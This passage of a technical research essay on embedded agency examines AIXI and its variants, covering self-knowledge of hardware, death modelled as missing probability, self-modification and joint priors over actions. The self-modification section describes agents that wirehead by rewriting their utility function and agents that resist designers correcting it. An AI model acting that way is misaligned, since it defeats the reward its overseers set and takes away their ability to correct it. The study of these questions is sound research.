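The outside-mind hypothesis makes no definite predictions until it specifies where the actions enter the machine. Suppose the robot's planning circuit chooses each action, a register holds the choice, and a cable carries it to the motors. Suppose also the robot reads the record of its actions from the register.

A technician could cut the cable. If the agent's actions entered at the motors, the wheels would keep turning. If they entered anywhere before the cut, the wheels would stop, as the physical hypothesis also predicts. One commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* claimed that an agent would quickly learn whether its output wire was intact. It probably would, but seeing the wheels stop would rule out only the versions of the outside-mind hypothesis in which the actions enter after the cut.

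The technician could also cross the wires between the planning circuit and the register, so that "left" becomes "right". A scanner on the planning circuit then shows "left" when the record shows "right". If the outside mind's choices entered at the planning circuit, the scanner and the record should show the same choice, so this test rules out that version too.

The version in which the actions enter at the register survives both tests. The action that the outside mind supposedly writes there is always the one the circuits have already put there, so no experiment on the robot can make the percepts differ. This roughly matches Wyeth's exception for the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions.

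An agent that treated its own actions as data could learn more. Suppose someone heats the planning circuit. The physical hypothesis predicts that half of the agent's choices will now be poor, while the outside-mind hypothesis predicts one in a thousand. Each poor choice moves the odds about 9 bits towards the physical hypothesis, and each good one moves them back by about 1 bit. AIXI cannot use this evidence because its actions don't change the weights of its hypotheses, but they do in Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study.

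The result of the test on BRAIN also depends on where the agent's output is recorded. If the agent changes BRAIN at a point after the record, its recorded output will differ from BRAIN's, which shows only that its actions pass through BRAIN. If it changes BRAIN at a point before the record, both outputs change and still match. This match is stronger evidence that the agent runs on BRAIN, because changing a separate computer that merely copied the agent would have made the outputs differ.

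A commenter called laofmoonster raised a similar question about the senses by asking what distinguishes reading glasses from retinas, since both filter what reaches the agent. In the commenter's example, an agent holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera, sees everything upside down except the glass, and concludes that the glass flips the image. The agent can remove the glass and compare, but it cannot do that with a filter that is always in place.

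An agent's experiments on itself are also limited because they can change what it is trying to observe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent outside the universe, which can "poke the universe and see what happens", with an embedded agent, which "is the universe poking itself". In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, TruePath argued that an agent cannot do certain experiments on its own memory, because intending to do them already changes the memory cells. For example, if the robot wanted to know what a cell holds when it is not planning anything, its plan to look might occupy that cell. TruePath suggested that we may have to experiment on others and assume that we are similar to them.

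A commenter called matheist similarly suggested that two identical agents with cameras might come to recognise each other after some practice in front of mirrors. A commenter called cromulented replied that the destruction of a twin is just one more percept, and that a full model of AIXItl does not fit into AIXItl's own hypothesis class. matheist then proposed putting several of these agents in a room and letting them read one another's percepts as well. The shortest program that accounts for both the other machines and the agent's own percepts may compute all of them in the same way, which would make damage to one machine evidence about the rest. The agent does not need the full model that cromulented ruled out to learn many facts about its hardware. If the robot watches ten robots of the same make lose their counts near the furnace, and its shortest hypothesis has one rule for all eleven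 memories, it has learned that its own memory may fail there too.

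## Death and self-modification as hypotheses

Suppose the robot now watches the baler, a press for empty cardboard boxes, crush another robot. It can learn that the baler would destroy it too only if its hypothesis class includes a hypothesis in which that happens. Similarly, it can learn that a fault or a technician would rewrite its program only if the class includes a hypothesis in which that happens.

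### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head rests on the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot expect to die, and that what it expects to experience just after the anvil lands depends on its past. If it has always lived in a lab, it will probably expect to keep seeing the lab. If its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it may expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. It may even expect to fly once it has no heavy body weighing it down.

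Xia replies that AIXI counts rewards only up to a time horizon, and that reaching the horizon is equivalent to dying. But the programmer sets the horizon in advance, as Bensinger points out, and a disaster could destroy AIXI long before then.

A program can describe death more directly by returning a blank picture and a reward of 0 in every cycle after the anvil lands, whatever action it receives. This is an ordinary computable environment, and it corresponds to the hypothesis "after this event my actions have no effect". Alternatively, the program might stop producing output. AIXI's class contains both kinds of program because it includes semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one.

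AIXI's one-line formula gives such programs some influence. It counts a program towards a plan's value only if the program outputs a percept in every cycle up to the last. Suppose ten cycles remain, each safe cycle earns a reward of 1, and one program's output stops when the anvil lands. That program adds ten times its weight to the value of leaving the anvil alone and nothing to the value of dropping it. If programs like this one have enough weight, AIXI has a reason to leave the anvil alone.

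Bensinger doubts they do. In the dialogue, Xia proposes adding a special output symbol for death and deleting every program that outputs anything else after it. Bensinger replies that a program with a special rule for something the agent has never experienced is longer than one that predicts more of the same. Xia points out that after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger thinks an agent's life will hardly ever look like this countdown. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a series of freak accidents while making toast, and asks what probability this person should give to the universe ending at the next attempt.

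If the special rule takes 30 bits, the programs without it start with an advantage of about a billion to one. But a program that simulates the physics of the warehouse may not need a special rule. Its bridge rule reads the robot's observations from transistors behind the camera. If the bridge rule reads the voltage at fixed points in the robot's body, it will return whatever is there after the simulated baler flattens the robot, perhaps zeros forever. If it searches the simulation for a camera chip and finds none, it will keep searching forever and the output will stop. Neither version includes a separate rule for death. A third version might switch to the nearest working camera and predict that the robot's experience continues. The outcome depends on which of these bridge rules is shortest, which depends on details of the hardware.

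In the comments, Bensinger wrote that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. Checking whether AIXI can do this requires a definition of death that fits its mathematics.

### Death as missing probability

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter give one in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent dies in cycle *t* if the environment returns no percept in that cycle. The agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so without the percept it cannot act again. Under a hypothesis ν, the probability of death is whatever the probabilities of the possible percepts leave over:

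$$L_\nu(h\,a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$$

Here *h* is the history before cycle *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *e*ₜ ranges over the possible percepts. If a hypothesis assigns probability 0.7 to a clear aisle, 0.2 to a blocked one, and zero to any other percept, the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. For any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure whose missing probabilities match it exactly.

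One could also define death as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept in every cycle. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that, for planning, this is equivalent to defining death as missing probability if the reward in that state is 0. They take an environment with missing probability and assign that probability to an added "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs. This makes the environment an ordinary probability distribution without changing the value of any policy, because the added histories contribute only zeros. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although no one explicitly gave it that reward.

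This hidden zero makes the agent's behaviour depend on the reward scale. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in cycle *t* are multiplied by 2^−*t*. Always choosing the safe action then has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has an expected value of 2/3.

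If we now subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action earns −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the risky one is better. In an environment without death, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of all policies equally. Here it lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 and that of the risky policy by only 1, because nothing is subtracted after the agent dies.

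Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, but warn that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

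A program may also stop producing output because it is stuck in a calculation unrelated to the agent's safety. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and they think it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. Under that interpretation, the hypothesis that gives 0.7 to a clear aisle and 0.2 to a blocked one leaves open how to divide the remaining 0.1 between them. They evaluate plans with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities do not add up to one. For a discounted sum of rewards, it gives the same values as the usual formula, so the agent acts the same under either interpretation. For more general goals, the choice of interpretation can change what the agent does.

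A designer could also rescale the mixture's predictions in every cycle so that they add up to one, as Solomonoff proposed. An agent with this prior never expects its percepts to end. It may still expect blank percepts and a reward of 0 forever, because the predictions of that hypothesis already add up to one.

### Why survivors become more confident

The agent may still never learn how likely its death is. Suppose that on every trip down the north aisle, an overloaded rack has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and destroying the robot. One hypothesis includes this risk. A second, the safe twin, is the same hypothesis with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so that the robot always survives. Each time the robot comes through, the risky hypothesis has given its percepts only 0.99 times the probability that the safe twin gave them. After *n* trips, the odds are

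$$\frac{w(\text{risky} \mid n\ \text{trips})}{w(\text{safe} \mid n\ \text{trips})} = \frac{w(\text{risky})}{w(\text{safe})} \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

If the risky hypothesis starts 10 bits ahead, or about a thousand to one, it loses that lead after about 690 trips. Only about one robot in a thousand survives that many. If these are its only two hypotheses, that robot now thinks the aisle is as likely to be safe as not, and it will grow more confident that the aisle is safe with every further trip it survives.

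Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that the odds between a risky environment and its safe twin never move back towards the risky one, because the only event that could move them back is the agent's death, which the agent cannot learn from. They call this an observation selection effect, since the agent only experiences histories in which it is alive.

The risky hypothesis and its safe twin make the same predictions about all the other robots and differ only about the observer, so watching the rack fall on other robots does not favor the risky hypothesis over its twin. Those observations may still rule out hypotheses on which the rack is stable or harmless to robots. Exempting the observer adds little to the twin's description length, because the same short routine turns any computable risky environment into its safe twin. The risky hypothesis therefore starts with a limited lead in prior probability,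 and enough narrow escapes will eliminate it.

As long as AIXI keeps receiving percepts, its estimate of the probability of death tends to zero for the actions it takes, whatever the true probability. This does not contradict Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which requires that the environment's probabilities sum to one, because here death is represented by missing probability. The theorem does apply if death is represented by a special percept instead, but it then assumes that the agent keeps receiving that percept and updating on it after its destruction, which no physical machine can do.

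Bensinger required AIXI to start without a conception of death and later arrive at one. The agent in the theorems does almost the opposite, since it has hypotheses about its death from the start and believes them less the more danger it survives.

The estimate may not fall for actions that AIXI never takes. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the risky environment and its safe counterpart assign the same probability to its percepts, so the odds between them never change. In the paper's words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

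### A machine that can only output 0

A damaged machine can keep receiving percepts. Suppose a puddle in the loading bay can short-circuit the chip that sends the robot's commands. If it does, the machine outputs only 0 from then on, the command to stand still, while the camera keeps working.

Let ν be an environment that responds to whatever command it receives. AIXI can describe the fault with a second environment, ν′, which discards the chosen action after the accident and substitutes 0:

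$$\nu'(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \begin{cases} \nu(e_t \mid h\,a_t) & \text{before the fault} \\ \nu(e_t \mid \hat{h}\,0) & \text{after the fault} \end{cases}$$

Here *ĥ* is the history with every action since the fault replaced by 0. An environment can ignore the actions it receives. If ν and the rule that determines when the fault occurs are both computable, then ν′ is computable too and belongs to AIXI's class.

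ν′ assigns percepts the same probabilities that ν does when a broken machine keeps sending it 0. Data that would support "my processor is stuck" therefore support ν′ equally. The description of ν′ is longer than that of ν by the number of bits needed to describe the fault and what triggers it, so ν′ has a lower prior weight.

The substitution also leads to the right plans. Suppose ten cycles remain, driving earns 1 per cycle and standing still earns 0. A shortcut through the puddle earns 3 in the first cycle. Under ν, the shortcut is worth 3 + 9 = 12 and the dry route 10. Under ν′, the shortcut is worth 3. AIXI's formula still maximizes over the action in each of the nine later cycles, but after the fault every action earns 0. The robot takes the dry route once it gives ν′ a probability above 2/9.

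It can gain that much confidence by watching other robots drive through puddles. It will learn nothing from its own accident if its record shows what the machine sent instead of what AIXI chose, as could happen at the furnace. A fault that corrupts the robot's memory raises further difficulties, because the robot needs that memory to interpret the evidence.

### Changes that are hard to substitute

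A string of zeros is easy to predict, but to replace the agent's actions with those of new software, an environment program has to compute what that software will do. AIXI's class contains every computable replacement, but a million-bit control program that the agent has never seen may lengthen the hypothesis by up to a million bits. If the replacement is as incomputable as AIXI, the class contains no exact simulation of it.

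AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, can be unable to simulate even a modest upgrade to itself. Suppose an upgrade raises the length limit *l* from 20 bits to 21. At *t* · 2^*l* steps per cycle, the new machine needs about two million times *t* steps to choose one action, so no program limited to *t* steps can find out what it will do by running it. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the general difficulty that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would need a model of itself as big as the whole agent.

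An agent may therefore find it easier to foresee damage than improvement. But it can decide whether an upgrade is worthwhile without predicting every action of the improved machine. "Robots with the new software move 30 percent more boxes" is a short hypothesis, and the robot can test it by watching others. Xia similarly says in the dialogue that a small program can encode generalizations about programs larger than itself.

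### Agents that do not foresee their own changes

The substitution works because the environment program discards the later actions, so it no longer matters that the planner assumes they will be optimal. A planner that knows about a change but leaves it out of the environment program gets no such protection. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this case. In their model, an action has two parts, a command to the world and the policy that will choose the next action. They assume that the agent's predictions of percepts depend only on the commands. This rules out an environment like ν′, so the agent can take a new policy into account only when it calculates the value of the future:

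$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbf{E}\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi}\big] \qquad\qquad Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbf{E}\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi'}\big]$$

Here *u* is the utility of the present cycle, γ is a discount factor, π is the current policy, π′ is the policy that the action installs, and *V* is the value of the future under a policy. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will make all later choices, whatever policy it installs now, while a realistic agent assumes that the new policy will make them.

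Suppose the current policy earns 1 per cycle forever and γ is 0.9, so its total value is 10. The agent could earn its usual 1 in this cycle while installing a policy that always outputs 0 and earns nothing. The ignorant agent values this switch at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as keeping its policy, while the realistic agent values it at 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent is always indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may wreck its own program by accident. Their examples of self-modification include a Mars rover that damages its computer by hitting a rock. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, however, every policy it later adopts chooses just as well by its original utility function. This holds for the histories that actually occur, but a later policy may still choose badly in situations that should never arise.

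An agent is typically ignorant if its designers assumed that its actions cannot affect the agent itself. But Everitt and colleagues note that even an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification could use the ignorant formula. Such an agent might know exactly what a command would do to its processor and still plan badly, because its formula ignores the consequences for its later choices.

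A third kind of agent, which they call hedonistic, judges each future cycle by the utility function it will have by then. In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent gives this change the highest possible value, 10 if γ is 0.9, no matter how badly it then plays. A realistic agent would not make the change, because its successor would win fewer games. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified utility function.

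These results do not explain how an agent would discover what a modification does. In the model, the agent knows the effect of every change in advance and can make any change at any time. Everitt and colleagues describe a general ability to learn these effects as an important next step. The model also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, not those caused by heat, water or technicians.

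### An agent that its environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already included changes made to the agent from outside. It begins with a "space-embedded" agent, whose code and memory are part of the environment. In every cycle the agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines which policy it gets. For example, a technician could install a different one. The agent's code still runs on a separate machine with unlimited computing power. A "space-time-embedded" agent has no such machine, because the environment performs its computations. One can picture this agent as the contents of one tape in a large machine that reads and writes that tape like any other.

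The value of such an agent is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the initial program, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by cycle *t*. π₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of these states before cycle *t*, and π₁:ₜ also includes cycle *t*. ρ gives the probability of each new state, *u* is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight of cycle *t*. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a given length. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

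This equation maximizes only over the initial program, before the first cycle. Unlike AIXI's formula, it does not maximize over later actions, so it does not assume that later choices will be good. Suppose ρ assigns a 50 percent chance to the puddle short-circuiting the robot's chip, and the ten cycles count equally. A program that takes the short cut is worth 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5, and one that takes the dry route is worth 10. The designers need no special rule for a stuck processor, because a robot that can only output 0 is one of the states that πₜ may take.

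The equation treats destruction in the same way. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterward. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and it may have to learn to dodge gliders. The program need not represent its utility function or death.

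When the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, gives it no reward and rewards every other agent.

The definition is general because it includes few assumptions about the world, which is also why it explains little about self-knowledge. Everything the robot might want to know about its chips is in ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal prior adjusted for whatever we know about our world, but they concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The equation ranks initial programs without specifying what the best one believes. That program might study its memory cells and correct its mistakes about them, or it might avoid heat by reflex. Orseau and Ring similarly avoid the problem of self-reference by scoring each program from outside,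 so the best one deals with self-reference only as far as that raises its score.

The definition comes with no counterpart of Solomonoff's convergence theorem because the equation does not describe a learner. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares treats the missing part as a problem of induction, in which an agent must use what it senses to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

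## When the agent's own actions must be predicted too

A universe that computes the agent also computes the agent's actions, so a hypothesis about such a universe has to predict them. The convergence theorem covers those predictions only if the process that chooses the actions is in the hypothesis class. Neither AIXI nor AIXItl meets this condition.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no program computes AIXI's choices. If one did, another program could use it to run an environment in which the reward is 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after it first does something else. If this environment takes 30 bits to describe, its weight starts at 2^−30, or about a billionth, and never falls below that as long as it matches what AIXI observes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so as the zeros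 accumulate, the average reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero and eventually below a billionth. Deviating then has a higher expected reward, because this environment would give 1 in every cycle after a deviation. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table. With a lifetime of 50 cycles and two possible percepts, the table has about 10¹⁵ entries, and some program prints it. The theorem rules out a single program that produces the right table for every lifetime.

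The difficulty arises even for a pure predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain why Solomonoff induction cannot predict itself. It has to compute the next bit of every hypothesis, including hypotheses that loop forever without producing one. To avoid getting stuck on these, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. The oracle works only for ordinary programs, and a predictor that consults it is not an ordinary program, so the predictor is outside its own hypothesis class. If the class also included programs that consult this oracle, the predictor would need a stronger oracle and would still be outside the class.

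AIXItl is computable, and its code can be short, since it only has to describe a search and state the two limits *l* and *t*. But it runs too slowly to belong to the class of programs it searches. Each choice takes about *t* · 2^*l* steps, and the class admits only programs that finish within *t*. Raising *t* does not help, because AIXItl's running time rises with it. Hutter would have preferred an agent that stays within *t* steps and does at least as well as every other program with that limit, but he notes that such an agent may not exist.

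### Predicting percepts without predicting actions

AIXI's hypotheses receive the agent's actions as input, so they do not have to explain them. The rule that turns actions into percepts may be simple even if no program generates the actions. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is fairly easy to learn, but a realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex.

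They prove that a mixture of the kind AIXI uses can learn such a rule at a fixed cost. Suppose a program of *k* bits computes the right answer from each input. Over an endless series of inputs, the probability that the mixture gives to anything but the right answer adds up to at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant. The bound holds for any inputs, including incomputable ones, because a new input leaves the mixture's value for the history unchanged:

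$$M(x_1, b_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}, b_{n-1}, x_n) = M(x_1, b_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}, b_{n-1})$$

Here the *x*'s are inputs and the *b*'s are answers. Only the answers are assigned probabilities. For AIXI, the inputs are actions and the answers are percepts, so AIXI can learn a computable environment even though its own policy is not in the class.

This no longer holds if the percepts depend on choices that no program can compute. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the agent is about to choose "left". To predict the lamp, an environment program would have to compute the agent's next choice, which is impossible if the agent is AIXI. The same problem arises in a warehouse that contains a second AIXI, whose actions affect what the first one sees.

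### Independent and joint priors

An agent that predicts its own actions needs a prior that covers them. One option is to pair every policy hypothesis π with every environment hypothesis ν and multiply their weights. Wyeth and Hutter define this prior as

$$\xi_{\text{dual}}(h) = \sum_{\pi,\,\nu} 2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}\;\pi(a \,\|\, e)\;\nu(e \,\|\, a)$$

where *a* and *e* are the actions and percepts in the history *h*. π(*a* ∥ *e*) is the probability that the policy produces the actions when it receives the percepts, and ν(*e* ∥ *a*) is the probability that the environment produces the percepts when it receives the actions. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own policy, makes the same assumption of independence.

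Because every term is a product, the whole sum splits into one factor for the policy and one for the environment, and updating preserves this split. A policy hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the actions well, and an environment hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the percepts well, but neither gain affects the weights in the other factor. The agent's percept predictions are essentially the same as AIXI's.

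A joint prior assigns weights to hypotheses about the whole history of actions and percepts. Suppose a fan cools the robot's planning circuit. If the fan works, each action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the battery lasts. If the fan has failed, every action is 0 and the battery will soon die. The two hypotheses start at even odds, and the robot's next ten actions are all 0. This run has probability 1/1,024 if the fan works and 1 if it has failed. The odds are now 1,024 to 1 that the fan has failed, so the robot expects the battery to die soon, even though none of its percepts has yet provided evidence of this.

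With an independent prior, the robot would learn from the ten zeros that its policy outputs 0, but its beliefs about the battery would not change. It could still consider an environment in which the battery dies after ten zeros, because environments take actions as input. It could also consider a policy that outputs 0 once a warning light comes on, because policies take percepts as input. But no pair of hypotheses directly represents the possibility that an unseen event in the world, the fan's failure, changed the policy.

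The difference is subtle because any joint distribution can be rewritten as a policy and an environment that together give every history the same probability. Wyeth and Hutter describe this construction but doubt that the resulting policy and environment are always lower semicomputable. Rewriting also changes the meaning. In the fan example, the zeros would become an input to the environment and lead to a dead battery.

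The two priors also count description length differently. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use "universe" for a hypothesis that describes the agent and its surroundings together. Suppose a second robot in the warehouse runs the same million-bit control program as the first. The independent prior counts the program twice, once in π and once in ν, but a universe can include it once and use it for both robots, which makes the joint hypothesis about a million bits shorter. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy and its environment informative about each other.

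### Joint AIXI and the echo

Joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter study, has the most direct kind of joint prior. It treats actions and percepts as one string and applies the Solomonoff mixture to that string. To evaluate an action *a* after a history *h*, it predicts the next percept *e* with

$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \sum_i w_i(h\,a)\;\nu_i(e \mid h\,a), \qquad w_i(h\,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

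Here *w*ᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis νᵢ. The new weight *w*ᵢ(*h a*) also depends on the probability νᵢ assigns to the agent's past actions and to the action it is now considering. It does not depend on actions the agent only intends to take later.

Joint AIXI takes the best action instead of drawing one at random from its predictions. The history therefore comes from a process that its prior may not include, and the convergence theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them, and ask whether the mixture still learns to predict the percepts.

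The test environment echoes each action. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, 0, the history is 00 11 11 00. AIXI's mixture learns this rule after a small, fixed amount of prediction error, whatever the actions are. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct echo does not converge to 1.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows how to construct such a series. An adversary picks a tiny threshold, say 2^−100, and watches estimates of the mixture's probabilities that rise over time. Whenever the estimate for one continuation passes the threshold, the adversary adds the other bit. For example, if the string so far is 01 and the estimate for 010 passes the threshold, the string becomes 011. Each step excludes a continuation with probability at least 2^−100, so the process must stop at some string *z*, after which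 the estimate for neither continuation ever passes the threshold.

But *z* itself has a fairly high probability, because a short program can carry out the same procedure given only the number 100. The program prints *z* and then waits forever for an estimate to pass the threshold. After *z*, the mixture therefore gives most of its probability to no further output. Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings with ever smaller thresholds, then write every bit twice to get a history for the echo.

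Suppose the history so far is 00 11 1 and the next percept should be 1. As an illustration, say the mixture gives 0.6 to a 1, 0.001 to a 0 and 0.399 to no output. If the probability of no output stands for death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter propose, joint AIXI assigns about a 40 percent chance to dying before the next percept. On the bad series, shortfalls of some fixed size keep recurring. Ten shortfalls like this one would reduce the probability of the whole series of correct echoes to about 0.6 percent, and in the long run that probability tends to zero. AIXI's mixture keeps the probability of the same echoes above a fixed positive number. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and the usual error bound does not carry over.

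The failure is limited even on the bad series. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, so the mixture can still be used to guess the next bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure may occur for some universal mixtures but not for all, depending on how the mixture is defined.

### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff's rescaling, called normalisation, removes the missing probability. In the example, the probability of a correct echo becomes 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised joint mixture learns every deterministic environment in the class. Its probability for the correct percept converges to 1 whatever the actions are, if the percepts never stop.

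The proof, also from Lattimore and colleagues, shows that wrong bits become improbable over time. A program that prints 00 11 10 gives its first false echo in the third cycle. A program that gives its first false echo after a million correct ones must in effect encode when to break the pattern. Such programs have about as much weight as programs that print the history and mark exactly where it ends. This weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that print the history so far, whether or not they continue.

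The last step rests on a result that Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, and they give a different proof that also shows how fast the errors shrink. The normalised mixture learns much less efficiently than AIXI's mixture. Its errors tend to zero, but their sum over *N* predictions can grow almost as fast as log *N*. This can happen even if the correct answer is always 0, because the inputs alone can cause the errors.

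The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the proven bound on it grows in proportion to *k*⁴ · 2^(2*k*), where *k* is the number of bits in the rule. For a 20-bit rule, that expression is more than 10¹⁷, whereas *k* ln 2, the main term in the bound for AIXI's mixture, is about 14. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the sum itself has to grow exponentially with *k*. They prove a polynomial bound for rules that depend only on the latest input and run within a fixed computable time limit.

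It is unclear how much the failure without normalisation matters in practice. The bad series of actions must be incomputable, because if a program could generate the actions, a slightly longer program could also generate the echoes, and Solomonoff's theorem would apply to the whole history. AIXI's policy is incomputable, but that does not guarantee an incomputable history, since an incomputable policy can still produce a very simple series of actions in a given environment.

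In the echo environment, the percept is also the reward, so action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. If joint AIXI settles on action 1, the history continues 11 11 11 forever, and the mixture soon predicts it well. Joint AIXI would produce the bad series only if it kept mixing zeros with ones in an incomputable pattern, giving up a reward with every zero. Nobody has shown that it would do this in any environment. Wyeth and Hutter write that they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

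The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments. If each echo were correct with a probability of 90 percent, a typical history might begin 00 11 10 00, and no known theorem guarantees that the normalised mixture would learn the rate for arbitrary actions. Lattimore and colleagues left this question open, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer is unlikely. The robot whose memory fails at random in one read out of 100 would therefore have no general guarantee of learning its own fault rate if it used a joint prior.

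### Treating one's own action as evidence

The weights Joint AIXI gives its hypotheses depend on the action it is considering, so it treats each possible action as evidence about the world. Suppose the robot can run a self-test that reduces its reward by 1 point and whose result it cannot use. Under one hypothesis, its memory is sound, and robots with sound memory choose the test nine times out of ten. Under the other, its memory is faulty, and robots with faulty memory choose the test one time in ten. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1/2. A robot with sound memory will later earn 10 points, and one with faulty memory will earn nothing.

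AIXI keeps the same weights whichever action it considers. It expects 5 − 1 = 4 points from running the test and 5 from skipping it, so it skips the test. When joint AIXI considers running the test, its probability that its memory is sound rises to 0.9, so it expects 9 − 1 = 8 points. When it considers skipping the test, that probability falls to 0.1, so it expects 1 point. Joint AIXI therefore runs the test, even though the test cannot repair its memory.

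This is evidential reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that resemble others around them. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. Each copy gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

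In the self-test example, joint AIXI's hypotheses about how robots choose lead it to raise the probability that its memory is sound from 1/2 to 0.9 after it runs the test. If its planner would also have chosen the test on faulty hardware, the choice was no evidence about the memory, and the probability should not have changed. A hypothesis that sound and faulty robots choose alike would avoid this mistake, but only if it outweighed the other two.

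Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise. Each joint hypothesis still predicts percepts, but its weight depends only on how well it predicted past percepts given the actions. This mixture gives the percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so AIXI's error bound still holds with an added constant. But the robot with the broken fan would learn nothing about its battery from the ten zeros.

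An agent that uses its own actions as evidence is guaranteed to converge only if its hypothesis class contains the true universe, including the process by which the agent learns and chooses. According to Wyeth and Hutter, reflective oracles were added because joint AIXI was presumed not to meet this condition. These oracles are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

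## Priors that include the agent itself

An agent's prior can cover its own choices only if some hypothesis computes what the agent will do. But the agent consults that same hypothesis when it decides, which seems to make this impossible. For example, a short program can look up a forecast of its own output and then output the opposite, so any definite forecast is wrong.

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction by using what they called a reflective oracle. Researchers have since used it, or a close relative, to build priors that include the agent. One way to compare the resulting agents is to ask whether each can learn that a given physical event will change its own policy. An example is the puddle that leaves the robot's chip able to output only 0.

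### An oracle that may toss a coin

A query to a reflective oracle specifies a program *T*, an input *x* and a number *p*. It amounts to asking whether *T* outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than *p*, and *T* may itself consult the oracle. In the version for programs that output 0 or 1, there must be a number *q* for every program and input such that

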